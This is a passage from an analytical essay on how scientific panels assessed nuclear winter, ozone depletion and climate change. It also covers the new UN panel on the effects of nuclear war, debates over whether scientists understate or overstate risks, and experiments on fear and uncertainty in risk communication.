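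Sagan compared the panels' verdicts. The National Research Council had called nuclear winter a "clear possibility" and thought the effects about as likely to be worse than its baseline as better. The Royal Society of Canada had called it a "formidable threat", and SCOPE had found great risks even for countries outside the war. Sagan concluded that a fairly broad consensus now held the danger to be "probably very grave". The quotations support a consensus that the danger deserved serious study, but Sagan himself added "probably" to the most cautious of them.

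SCOPE's main contribution was to shift attention from temperature to food. Its scientists and the Canadian society found that cooling of two or three degrees would do little harm to Canadian wheat and barley, but that one more degree could make the crops fail. SCOPE also estimated that if every country had to live by subsistence farming without imported fuel, fertiliser or seed, the Earth could support only about a tenth of its population. Sagan acknowledged that this was not a forecast, but it explains why the danger did not fall by half when the predicted cooling did.

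The reviewers then mostly went back to their other work. SCOPE held some follow-up meetings and a UN group published a study in 1988, but no permanent panel was responsible for explaining how later results changed the verdict. When Schneider and Thompson lowered the estimate in 1986, readers had to choose between Sagan's interpretation and Russell Seitz's, whereas an ozone scientist in the same position could have waited for the next assessment.

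Research money was also short. Sagan complained that the US government had advertised a programme of $50 million over five years but provided only $5.5 million in the first, much of it for work already planned. Most of that money went to the Defense Department and the weapons laboratories, and only $500,000 went to the National Science Foundation. Almost nothing went to biology, on the grounds that scientists had to be sure of the climate first. Ross recounts that after the Cold War many scientists and officials turned to other subjects for nearly two decades.

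A standing panel might not have helped much in those years. Ozone and climate panels have new measurements to assess every time they meet, but a nuclear winter panel in 1995 would have had few new studies and no observations of an actual nuclear winter. The lack of a panel partly resulted from the theory's weak position and also contributed to it.

### The UN panel on nuclear war

The United Nations is now trying again with an independent scientific panel on the physical effects and social consequences of nuclear war, which the General Assembly voted to create on 24 December 2024, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. The secretary-general appointed 21 members in July 2025, and their report is due in 2027. The chair, Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto, told diplomats in October 2025 that one working group covers blast, fire, radiation and climate, a second covers people,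 farming and ecosystems, and a third studies how the damage would spread through trade, finance and government (Cetto 2025, *Briefing by Prof. Ana María Cetto*). The panel must say where scientists agree and where they need more research.

The panel's membership is a good answer to the split between universities and weapons laboratories. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* lists Georgiy Stenchikov, who worked on the Soviet nuclear winter model in 1983 and later published with Robock. It also lists Manvendra Dubey of Los Alamos, the laboratory that found no nuclear winter in its simulations. Ross cites Dubey as an example of a weapons scientist who raises national security while urging colleagues to be "very even handed". If Dubey and Stenchikov can agree on a paragraph about smoke, it will be more useful than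 another exchange of papers. Laura Revell, an atmospheric chemist from New Zealand, also sits on the ozone treaty's environmental effects panel and knows how a standing assessment works.

Some of the people around the panel have weakened it by stating conclusions in advance. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, became one of its deputy chairs at the first meeting in September 2025. He told reporters that he hoped to influence nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war would "annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. Of the claims biologists made in 1983, this one had the least evidence. In April 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu (2026), promised in *Side Event on the Independent Scientific Panel* that the panel did not aim "to be alarmist or to sensationalize". In the same speech she assumed that the consequences could be existential and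 said that the UN must explain why nobody can win a nuclear war. She may well be right, but a critic could reasonably ask whether the panel was free to conclude otherwise.

Britain, France and Russia voted against creating the panel, while 144 countries, including China and eight NATO members, voted for it, according to UNA-UK. Riley, in *The devastating consequences of a nuclear war are already clear*, gave Britain's reasons: the world had long known the facts, the panel's aims were vague, and it could not produce new evidence. But a panel can make new findings from old evidence, as the Ozone Trends Panel did when it found a worldwide ozone loss in data that others had collected. It is also hard to call the facts settled, since in 2025 the National Academies found large uncertainties at every stage.

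Finland and Sweden, once champions of disarmament, now belong to NATO. According to Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), workshop participants said that Nordic governments had abstained on UN resolutions about the effects of nuclear war, reportedly because they feared that others would use the findings against NATO's policy of deterrence. These governments may not believe the panel's report, however good it is.

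The panel consulted governments and campaign groups in New York on 30 April 2026, where campaigners asked for regular contact with its members, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). UNODA's *Session Program* (2026) listed a session for the panel in Geneva on 18 September. In November, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) introduced a collection of papers meant to help bring such assessments into policy. But the General Assembly has asked the panel for only one report. Unless the Assembly renews the mandate, the panel will resemble SCOPE's review more than the IPCC, which the UN used as the model for its new panel on artificial intelligence, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*.

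### Did panels save the ozone layer?

People who want a new panel often cite ozone. Governments did act after scientists assessed the evidence, but several other things happened at the same time.

Substitutes for CFCs, the usual rival explanation for the treaty, made it easier to accept, but the prospect of a treaty also sped up their development. DuPont had shelved much of its research on substitutes around 1980, when new regulation looked unlikely. In 1986 it said that it could have them ready in about five years if the rules created a market. The new refrigerants were expected to cost several times as much as CFCs, but this mattered little because the gas is a small part of the price of a refrigerator.

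DuPont had commercial reasons to change sides. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays, and American producers feared that Congress would restrict them further while European rivals kept selling. In September 1986 Fay's alliance supported international limits, which would also bind those rivals. This is compatible with Fay's explanation that the assessment had persuaded the companies, because a company finds the evidence for regulation easier to accept when it expects to gain from it.

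The ozone hole over Antarctica had less influence on the original treaty than many people suppose. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, wrote that the delegates set it aside because nobody had yet proved what caused it. Aircraft were still collecting the decisive chlorine measurements when governments signed on 16 September 1987. The delegates had seen the satellite pictures, however, so the hole may have led them to agree sooner. It certainly helped to justify the stricter limits of 1990.

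The risk of skin cancer gave rich countries a selfish reason to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the treaty would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits of nearly $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has used these figures to argue that the United States would have gained even by acting alone. With benefits 170 times the costs, the treaty could still have been worthwhile even if the estimate were badly wrong. The agency needed a forecast of ozone loss to estimate the number of cancers, and a forecast from a joint assessment was harder for opponents to dispute.

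Climate change offers a partial test of whether a respected panel is enough to make governments act. The IPCC copied much of the ozone assessments' method, and Watson, who had organised the ozone reviews, chaired the IPCC from 1997 to 2002. Emissions still kept rising, so a respected panel is not enough when the remedy is expensive and the main producers resist.

### The end of the Cold War

No standing panel assessed nuclear winter, but the danger from it shrank anyway. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today, still far more than Sagan wanted. The obvious explanation is that the Soviet Union could no longer afford the arms race and then collapsed. Most of the cuts came after the two sides had stopped expecting to fight.

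The historian Paul Rubinson argues that colleagues have been too quick to dismiss nuclear winter as a political movement, and that it influenced the debate over nuclear weapons in the United States and resonated in the Soviet Union. There is good evidence that it reached leaders in both countries. Congress required the Pentagon to report on it in 1985. That February, Reagan told the *New York Times* that many reputable scientists thought a nuclear war might wipe out the Earth as we know it, and recalled a volcanic eruption that had brought snow in July. Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that the work of Russian and American modellers had been a great stimulus to act.

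The nuclear winter theory influenced debate, but there is less evidence that it changed policy. The Pentagon's report left American strategy as it was, and Reagan went on pursuing the missile shield that Sagan opposed. Gorbachev's recollection is stronger evidence, but he gave it long after the event and had good reason to credit conscience rather than bankruptcy. Newspapers and peace activists on both sides took up the theory, which shows that it spread, but not that negotiators gave up any missiles because of it.

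The main candidate causes line up like this:

| | Ozone | Climate | Nuclear winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing panel | From 1989 | From 1988 | None |
| Affordable alternative | Within reach by 1986 | Not in the 1990s; solar and wind power are cheap now | Arms cuts save money but need a rival's consent |
| Those who had to change | DuPont backed limits in 1986 and a phase-out in 1988 | Many fossil fuel companies resisted | The Pentagon kept its strategy |
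| Visible sign | Antarctic hole | Gradual warming | None without a war |
| Result | Production down by more than 95% | Emissions at a record | Warheads down by more than four-fifths |

Climate change shows that a standing panel is not enough to make governments reduce a danger, and the fall in warheads shows that they can reduce one without a panel. The ozone case had every advantage in the table, so comparing it with the other two cannot show how much each advantage contributed. All three results are consistent with crediting either the panels or the substitutes for the success on ozone.

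Dates within a single case are more informative. The Ozone Trends Panel's report came out between Heckert's letter of 4 March 1988 and DuPont's announcement of 24 March. The price of substitutes hardly changed in that time, the treaty had already been signed and the ozone hole was already well known. DuPont may have been planning the change for months and used the report as an occasion, though its chairman would then have been defending a position he was about to abandon. Historians could look for a similar sequence in the Soviet and American arms control archives, such as a negotiating position that officials revised soon after a briefing on nuclear winter.

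## Avoiding understatement

An assessment panel may agree on a figure that is too low. Newspapers had attacked NASA when its 1992 warning about Arctic ozone did not come true, but Brysse and colleagues knew of no comparable attack by environmentalists on scientists for not being dramatic enough. They proposed that scientists therefore tend to choose the less alarming of the estimates their evidence allows, and called this "erring on the side of least drama". If they are right, scientists who try too hard to avoid the charge of apocalypticism leave people unprepared.

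### Projections, outcomes and interviews

Their clearest example was sea level. In 2001 the IPCC projected an average rise of less than 2 millimetres a year, but satellites measured 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Temperatures rose by 0.33 °C in the 16 years after 1990, which was in the upper part of the projected range. Leaving out the carbon that thawing permafrost would release also lowered the IPCC's projections. Permafrost holds about 1,670 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the air.

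Between 2008 and 2011 Keynyn Brysse interviewed ozone scientists and Jessica O'Reilly interviewed specialists on the West Antarctic ice sheet. Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the ozone hole, suggested that scientists' best guesses for many of the IPCC's scenarios had been worse than the published figures. Neil Harris, a contributor to two IPCC reports, said that every report had underemphasised the more extreme possibilities. He thought the attacks on Ben Santer had made later authors more cautious. Such testimony is the most direct evidence of a bias towards understatement, because it describes a gap between what scientists believed and what they published. It is also weak evidence, because both men were ozone specialists giving their impressions of other people's work.

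Brysse and colleagues doubted that fear of political attack fully explained scientists' caution, because geologists had shown the same caution when no industry or party cared about the result. When the Alvarezes blamed an asteroid for the death of the dinosaurs, many palaeontologists resisted the idea partly because it was so dramatic. The palaeontologist Dale Russell wrote that his colleagues favoured explanations that satisfied "the principle of minimum astonishment". On this view, scientists prize restraint and so ask for more evidence when a result is startling.

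A simple model shows how far such a fear could move an estimate. Suppose each unit of over-prediction costs a scientist *a* and each unit of under-prediction costs *b*. The scientist minimises the expected cost by reporting the number *r* for which

P(true value is below *r*) = b / (a + b)

If over-predicting and under-predicting are equally harmful, *r* is the median. If over-predicting is four times as harmful, *r* is the 20th percentile, and the true value has an 80 percent chance of exceeding it. An engineer designing a sea wall may face the reverse, because people drown if the wall is too low, while building it too high only wastes concrete. The engineer then needs a height that the sea has a 20 percent chance of exceeding.

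### The sea-level range of 2007

The West Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea level by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. In the years before the IPCC's 2007 report, scientists saw parts of it changing much faster than their models had simulated. The IPCC could calculate reasonably well how much seawater would expand as it warmed and how much ice would melt from mountain glaciers and the surfaces of the ice sheets, but not how much faster the ice sheets would slide into the sea. Brysse and colleagues describe four ways the IPCC could have handled this uncertainty.

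| Option | What readers would have learned |
|---|---|
| Use the existing ice-sheet models and explain their faults | A complete total, with part of it from models that observations had contradicted |
| Give results from several simpler methods and discuss how credible each was | A wide spread, and the fact that experts disagreed |
| Present the total without faster ice flow as a probable lower bound | The least rise to expect, with no upper limit |
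| Assume that ice flow would stay roughly constant, and add a caveat | A range that looked complete unless they read the caveat |

The authors chose the fourth option and published a range of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by the end of the century. The upper figure in their previous report was 0.88 metres, so many journalists wrote that the IPCC had reduced its forecast.

Richard Alley, a lead author, said that many people had wanted the IPCC to extrapolate, but "we dug our heels in" because they did not know enough to give an answer. That was a good reason to reject the second option, since the simpler methods had not yet been peer reviewed, but a poor reason to reject the third, which needed no new science. Putting "at least" before the result of the same calculation would have made it less misleading.

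The IPCC has since raised its 2007 range for sea-level rise, though nobody can yet say that the earlier range was wrong. Its current projection, from 2021, is a likely rise of 0.44 to 0.76 metres by 2100 with intermediate emissions, and 0.63 to 1.01 metres with very high ones. The 2007 range for the highest emissions, which imply about the same warming as the very high emissions in the 2021 projection, was 0.26 to 0.59 metres, so it ended just below where the new range begins.

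### Hansen's reticence

In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, Hansen (2007) complained about the 2007 range, among other things. He had testified in a lawsuit by car makers that the sea was likely to rise by more than a metre this century if emissions kept growing. Their lawyer asked which glaciologists publicly agreed with him and demanded, "Name one!" Hansen could not do so on the spot, though glaciologists had expressed deep concern to him in private.

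Hansen suspected that scientists benefited from being cautious. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer had warned that warming could destroy the West Antarctic ice sheet, and Hansen noticed that people treated the scientists who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative. Hansen also recalled that the US Department of Energy withdrew promised funding after he published a 1981 paper on the effects of fossil fuels. He admitted that he could not prove that scientists were reticent.

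Hansen offered a calculation of his own. If melting ice sheets added 1 centimetre to sea level between 2005 and 2015, and the amount doubled every decade, the total by 2095 would be

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 centimetres

or about 5 metres. He said he could not prove that the doubling time was ten years, and the result depends almost entirely on it. With a doubling time of 20 years, the total is only about half a metre. Satellite measurements put the ice sheets' contribution at about 1 millimetre a year in the late 2010s, half of what his example required for that decade. Hansen may have been right about his colleagues' reticence, but that did not make his own number a good one.

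### The Nierenberg report

A committee can also play down a danger in its advice without lowering any of its estimates. In 1983 a US National Academy of Sciences committee under William Nierenberg, who later helped found the Marshall Institute, published a report on carbon dioxide. Academy committees usually write as a group, but members of this one signed separate chapters, according to LitCharts, a study guide to *Merchants of Doubt*. Five chapters by scientists described the likelihood and effects of warming. In two others, economists argued that adapting would be cheaper than taxing fossil fuels, and that nobody knew how future people would live or what they would want.

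Oreskes, Conway and Shindell (2008), in *From chicken little to Dr. Pangloss*, argue that the committee challenged an emerging consensus. Climate scientists at the time expected 2 to 3 °C of warming, probably by the middle of the 21st century, and a sea-level rise of at least 70 centimetres. Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, who include the chairman's son and daughter, replied that the conclusions belonged to the whole committee and matched the science of the day. Family loyalty gives them a motive to defend the chairman, but that does not show their reply is wrong.

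Neither account gives much support for a least-drama bias. If Oreskes and her colleagues are right, Nierenberg's politics explain the report better than scientific restraint does. If his family is right, the report contained no understatement to explain. The advice to wait also depended on a judgement about costs, which physicists' restraint could not have settled.

### Over-predictions and accurate ones

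Brysse and colleagues relied on published comparisons, and people are more likely to publish a comparison when the result surprises them. They called one, the *Copenhagen Diagnosis* of 2009, an independent analysis by a different group of scientists, but Stefan Rahmstorf co-wrote both it and the 2007 comparison it seemed to confirm.

Several cases count against the thesis. The first IPCC report overestimated both sea-level rise and warming. The IPCC's mistake about Himalayan glaciers was also a gross exaggeration, though it falls outside the study by Brysse and colleagues, which dealt mainly with the IPCC's physical science reports. One of the two cases they examined in detail, the Arctic ozone warning, was itself an over-prediction, so it can help explain why scientists became cautious but cannot show that their estimates were too low.

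Temperature projections have generally been accurate, rather than timid or alarmist. In 2020 the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and three colleagues compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with observed temperatures. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did after the researchers accounted for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences on climate. When a *New York Times* opinion article claimed that scientists had badly underestimated climate change, the fact-checking site Science Feedback asked specialists to review it. Alexis Berg of Harvard replied that climate scientists had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

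The evidence for understatement is therefore good for ice and sea level but poor for temperature. A simpler explanation than fear of drama is that modellers leave out processes they do not understand. Models underestimated ozone loss, for example, because they lacked the cloud chemistry behind the ozone hole.

### The worst case that became the forecast

Many researchers made the opposite mistake when they chose emissions scenarios. RCP8.5, the highest of four pathways that modellers published in 2011, had carbon dioxide emissions tripling by 2100 and coal use growing fivefold. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, places it at about the 90th percentile of scenarios without climate policy. Many scientists nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", partly because the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them communicated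 badly with each other.

The error was widespread. *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie, 2022) found that RCP8.5 and its successor accounted for roughly half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's two latest reports on impacts. *Media Coverage (or not) of RCP8.5 RIP* (Pielke, 2026) counted more than 2,600 studies using the high-end scenarios in the first months of 2026.

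Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) dropped the old high-emissions scenario in April 2026, when they set out the pathways that will inform the next IPCC reports in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They wrote that such high emissions "have become implausible", citing cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, calculated that the new high scenario leads to 3.3 °C of warming in 2100, compared with 4.7 °C for the old one.

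President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) pointed out that the IPCC had admitted no such thing and does not create the scenarios behind the projections. But scientists had made the attack easier by treating a worst case as the expected one. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7 °C of the 1.7 °C difference in warming between the old worst case and the present course to real progress, and the rest to replacing a scenario that had never been likely.

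The argument has since shifted to warming after 2100. Hausfather estimates that if today's policies continue, the world has a one-in-four chance of passing 4 °C by 2150. Pielke (2026), in *Fool Us Once*, accuses him of bringing RCP8.5 back by extending projections past 2100. The complaint is partly fair, because the modellers did not base the emissions after 2100 on any model of policy or the economy. The extended figures usefully show what would happen if people kept emitting, but they do not forecast that people will.

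Thousands of papers built on an extreme scenario are evidence against a strong, general bias towards least drama. The two failings can coexist, however, because authors who must agree on a consensus have reason to be cautious, while a researcher looking for the effects of warming will find them more easily in a scenario with a lot of warming.

### "Climate Endgame" and its critics

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cited the least-drama thesis in calling for more research on whether climate change could cause societal collapse or human extinction. It reported that the IPCC had written less about warming of 3 °C or more than its likelihood warranted. It also proposed definitions for key terms. For example, it defined "global catastrophic risk" as the chance of losing a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. A threshold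 like this is more precise than the word "catastrophic" alone, which people use for anything from a bad harvest to extinction.

Burgess and colleagues agreed that such outcomes deserved study but thought extreme scenarios already got too much attention. Under the emissions scenarios they considered plausible, economic losses would be about 2 to 15 percent of world output in 2100, while income per person would still more than double in most countries. They also warned that frightening forecasts can do harm, as when exaggerated fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation and China's one-child policy. Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, worried that the research could make people feel hopeless and do nothing.

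Kemp and colleagues, in their *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), answered that high emissions and catastrophe are different things. This was their best point, because a study can use RCP8.5 to estimate wheat yields without asking what hungry governments would do. They then listed five stages at which things could go wrong, from emissions to society's response, and supposed that each had a 99 percent chance of avoiding disaster:

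1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5%

The arithmetic is correct, but the 99 percent figure is invented. At 99.9 percent per stage, the result is 0.5 percent. The calculation shows that small risks add up but doesn't estimate the total.

### Reporting an extreme outcome without endorsing it

The IPCC's 2021 report contains a good model for describing low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes. Separately from its likely ranges for sea level, the IPCC stated with low confidence that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 could not be ruled out under very high emissions, because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets. Unlike Ehrlich and his colleagues in their remark on extinction, the IPCC specified the process, the amount, the date and the emissions required. Engineers can plan sea walls for that number, and journalists have no excuse for calling it the forecast. The IPCC will need to recalculate the figure, since modellers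 have now dropped the emissions scenario behind it.

When scientists can estimate probabilities, they can report the extreme outcome alongside the middle one. For a preliminary version of the new medium scenario, Hausfather and colleagues estimated a median warming of 2.8 °C in 2100 and about a 2 percent chance of reaching 4 °C. Van Vuuren and colleagues declined to assign probabilities to the scenarios themselves, because the available methods depend on judgements that many researchers do not share, but they warned that the highest and lowest scenarios were less likely than those in between. That warning needs to appear with every graph, or users may again mistake the highest scenario for the expected one.

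Asking experts one at a time can reveal whether a group is understating a risk. In 2019 Jonathan Bamber and colleagues asked 22 ice-sheet specialists for their own probability ranges and gave more weight to those who had done better on test questions. For high emissions, the combined 90 percent range included a sea-level rise of more than 2 metres by 2100. A scientist can give an alarming answer this way without having to defend it to colleagues or lawyers.

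Hansen accepted that the IPCC's caution helped make its conclusions authoritative, but he wanted the National Academy of Sciences to produce a separate, plainly written study of the ice sheets. A panel appointed to study extremes may exaggerate them, so its members should have to state how likely each outcome is and what observation would rule it out.

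## Choosing the tone and stating uncertainty

A scientist with an honest estimate of a danger still has to decide how frightening to make it sound and how much doubt to express. Psychologists have tested both choices in experiments, mostly on climate change. The results seem to conflict, partly because the psychologists measured different things. A message can persuade people that a danger is real without moving them to act. It can also do both but make people trust the speaker less.

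### Dire messages and disbelief

People who argue for a calmer tone often cite *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), in which Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly. Someone who holds that belief strongly may find it easier to doubt global warming than to accept that innocent people will suffer from it.

In the first of two experiments, 97 students read an article about global warming that ended with either disaster or possible solutions. Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical after reading the version that ended in disaster. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, the second experiment had 45 online participants in 15 American cities. Half unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others unscrambled sentences with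 the opposite message. After watching alarming videos, those who had unscrambled the sentences about justice prevailing were more sceptical about climate change and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

The second experiment was far too small. With 22 or 23 people in each group, researchers have a good chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a short message. They would detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations only about one time in six. When researchers do detect an effect in such a small study, they usually overestimate its size.

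Feinberg and Willer later raised this problem themselves. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021) called the original studies underpowered and proposed repeating them with 6,860 people. The proposal doesn't show whether the original findings hold, but experiments that the original researchers think need repeating are a poor basis for a rule about tone.

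The opposite finding is also in doubt. In 2018 Chris Skurka and colleagues reported that a threatening message about climate change made young adults more worried and more inclined towards activism. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same materials and a similar group, but the main effects did not reappear, according to FORRT, which keeps a record of replications.

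### Larger tests of fear

Fear looks more useful in the research as a whole. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by 0.29 standard deviations, so a random person who saw the frightening message would score higher than a random person in the comparison group about 58 percent of the time. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

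Frightening messages worked better when people were also told they could do something effective, and when the recommended action was a single one, such as getting vaccinated, rather than a repeated one, such as exercising. Rowland and Molina's warning had both advantages, because anyone could switch to a different deodorant. Readers of Sagan's *Parade* article could do nothing comparable about nuclear weapons.

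Much of this research concerns health, where people can often protect themselves without waiting for a treaty. It also measures persuasion rather than accuracy. A false warning might have persuaded people just as well, and these experiments could not measure how people would feel about the speaker after learning it was false.

For climate change, the largest test is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024). It randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 exercises or to a control group that read a passage of literature. One exercise used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. The table compares it with the exercise that did best on each outcome.

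| Outcome | Doom and gloom | Best exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No clear effect | Making the danger feel close, +2.3% |
| Support for climate policies | No clear effect overall | Writing a letter to a future generation, +2.6% |
| Willingness to share climate information | +12.1% | Doom and gloom |
| Work on a task that paid for tree planting | Less work | None did better than the control |

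The frightening messages reduced support for climate policies among people whose initial belief in climate change was below about 65 on a 100-point scale. The average effect does not show this difference between audiences. People who already believed were willing to share the information, so a scientist who judged a warning by how often people shared it could easily miss the loss of support among doubters.

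The tree-planting result is harder to interpret. Participants had to search through numbers, and each page they finished paid for a tree. Doom and gloom may have made the effort seem futile. But the hopeful exercise of writing to a future generation also reduced tree planting. The exercises that reduced it took the most time, so people may have been tired of the survey.

Academics who tried to forecast the American results predicted the effects on tree planting no better than a simple rule, such as assuming no effect. Scientists therefore have little reason to trust their intuitions about which tone will move people to act.

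Stronger words may add little. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* tested two messages on 10,527 people. One stated that scientists agree humans are causing climate change, and the other added that scientists agree it is a crisis. Both corrected misperceptions about the consensus, but adding the word "crisis" brought no further benefit. Neither message directly increased support for public action.

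Hope did better in a test of 17 kinds of message on 31,324 Americans, according to The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026). The most consistently effective message was that acting together works and is emotionally rewarding. This fits the older finding that fear works better when people also hear what they can do.

*Fanning the flames or burning out* found that people who read a different threatening climate story on each of three consecutive days remained as frightened on the third day as on the first. This is evidence against the argument, made by some people, that repeated warnings numb the public. But three days is too short to settle whether people grow numb to a warning that has been in the news since 1988.

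None of this shows how a frightening tone affects trust in the scientist. *Megastudy testing 20 information interventions to strengthen trust in climate scientists* notes that there is still little evidence on what strengthens such trust. It cites one promising 2024 experiment in which people rated climate scientists as more skilled after reading about the field's long history. A scientist might therefore gain more from mentioning Arrhenius's 1896 calculation than from using stronger language.

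### Giving a range and admitting ignorance

There is better evidence on how stating uncertainty affects trust. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019), Howe, MacInnis and colleagues showed 1,174 American adults a forecast that the sea would rise by about 4 feet over the next 100 years. One group read only that forecast, a second also read a worst case of 7 feet, and a third read both the worst case and a best case of 1 foot.

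Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) reports that high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points more common among people who read a prediction's full range than among those who read a single number. The worst case alone produced no such gain.

Half of the participants also read that storm surge could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways". This sentence eliminated the benefit of the range and left high trust 4.9 points below the level for the single number. Only about 200 people read each combination, so both figures could be off by several points. The sentence mentioned only that the effects could get worse, so it may have reduced trust by sounding one-sided as well as by admitting ignorance.

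In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that when people were told a number was uncertain, they noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and its source only slightly less. Their five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people and covered present facts such as unemployment figures and global warming. Most of the loss of trust came from vague verbal statements that a figure might be higher or lower, while numerical ranges did little or no harm. This supports the IPCC's practice of attaching numbers to words like "likely".

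Scientists who give a range can therefore expect to lose little trust and perhaps to gain some. Telling people that nobody can measure the unknown is riskier, because readers can't plan for a sea-level rise described only as "unpredictable" the way they can for one of 1 to 7 feet. Reporting disagreement among experts seems riskier still. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed the experiments in 2020 and found that reports of disagreement often reduced trust or belief, while error ranges and probabilities usually did not.

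Lauren Howe suggested that scientists could emphasise uncertainty that has predictable bounds and avoid overwhelming the public with factors nobody can quantify. This is sensible, but a scientist who took it too far would hide the largest uncertainties because they are the hardest to measure. In nuclear winter, those include how the fires would burn and how governments would respond. A better approach is to put bounds on as much as possible. For example, an engineer can often estimate how high a storm surge would reach in a particular harbour, even if nobody can predict the date of the storm.

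Openness can also make a message more trusted but less persuasive. In 2022 John Kerr and colleagues gave British adults either a persuasive message about nuclear power or a balanced one that included risks and uncertainties. Readers trusted the balanced message more, but those who read the persuasive one supported nuclear power more strongly. The experiment illustrates Schneider's "double ethical bind". A scientist who expects to be giving warnings for decades has more reason to choose the balanced version than a campaigner who needs a vote next week.

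### "The Uninhabitable Earth"

Climate scientists have also had to decide how to respond when an ally exaggerates. In July 2017 the journalist David Wallace-Wells published "The Uninhabitable Earth" in *New York* magazine, describing a future of lethal heat, famine and unbreathable air. It became the most-read article in the magazine's history.

Michael Mann, a climate scientist best known for a graph of temperatures over the past thousand years, objected within days that the article overstated the threat of a sudden release of methane from thawing permafrost. Researchers had also corrected one satellite record that had shown too little warming, which brought it closer to the others, but the article claimed that the new data showed the planet warming more than twice as fast as scientists had thought. More than a dozen scientists reviewed the article for Climate Feedback and gave it a poor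 rating for credibility.

In response to the corrections, *New York* revised the satellite passage and published an annotated version with sources. Wallace-Wells had said that he was describing where the planet was heading without aggressive action, rather than predicting what would happen. But he relied heavily on the highest emissions scenario. Scientists were partly at fault for this, because many of them were presenting that scenario as business as usual.

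Mann's psychological argument was weaker than his factual objections to the article. With two co-authors, he argued in the *Washington Post* that doomsday scenarios were as harmful as climate change denial, but no experiment had shown this. In *Scientific American*, Vlasceanu's team later applied their 63-country results to the dispute and concluded that each side was partly right, since gloom encourages sharing but can also discourage people from acting. Their results have no bearing on whether the article was accurate.

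### Extinction Rebellion's billions of deaths

Extinction Rebellion, a British protest movement founded in 2018, made a much larger claim. Roger Hallam, one of its founders, told the BBC in 2019 that climate change would kill 6 billion people this century (more than three-quarters of the world's population in 2019), adding, "that's what the science predicts".

In an excerpt from *Riders on the Storm* (2020) on RealClimate, the Scottish writer Alastair McIntosh checks the footnote to a similar claim in Hallam's manifesto and finds that the cited paper did not predict billions of deaths. Hallam had worked out the number himself from a scenario of 5 °C of warming. When Climate Feedback asked experts about the claim, their answers ranged from "an illustration of a worst-case scenario" to "wild speculation". Ken Caldeira of the Carnegie Institution said he knew of no good peer-reviewed study that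 indicated a substantial probability of 6 billion deaths.

Scientists also challenged Jem Bendell, a professor at a British business school. In 2018 he posted "Deep Adaptation", a paper that had failed peer review. It said climate change would inevitably cause society to collapse in the near term, and people downloaded it half a million times within a year. At Bendell's request, Gavin Schmidt, who succeeded Hansen as director of NASA's Goddard Institute, sent him a list of specific errors. Bendell offered two minor corrections and two clarifications but withdrew none of his main points.

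Schmidt's criticism did little to change Bendell's mind, but it gave reporters and worried readers something to check. Will Steffen, a retired climate scientist, thought Bendell might be "ahead of the game" in warning people what to prepare for. Steffen's view is a fair defence of preparing for the worst, but it doesn't support the word "inevitable".

One of the most extreme forecasts has proved wrong. Guy McPherson, a retired ecologist at the University of Arizona whom Bendell cited, predicted in 2018 that there would be no humans on Earth by 2026. Climate sceptics have also made wrong forecasts. Peter Taylor, an English ecologist, predicted in 2009 that the world was about to cool, but ten years later he told McIntosh that the record warmth was just as one could expect.

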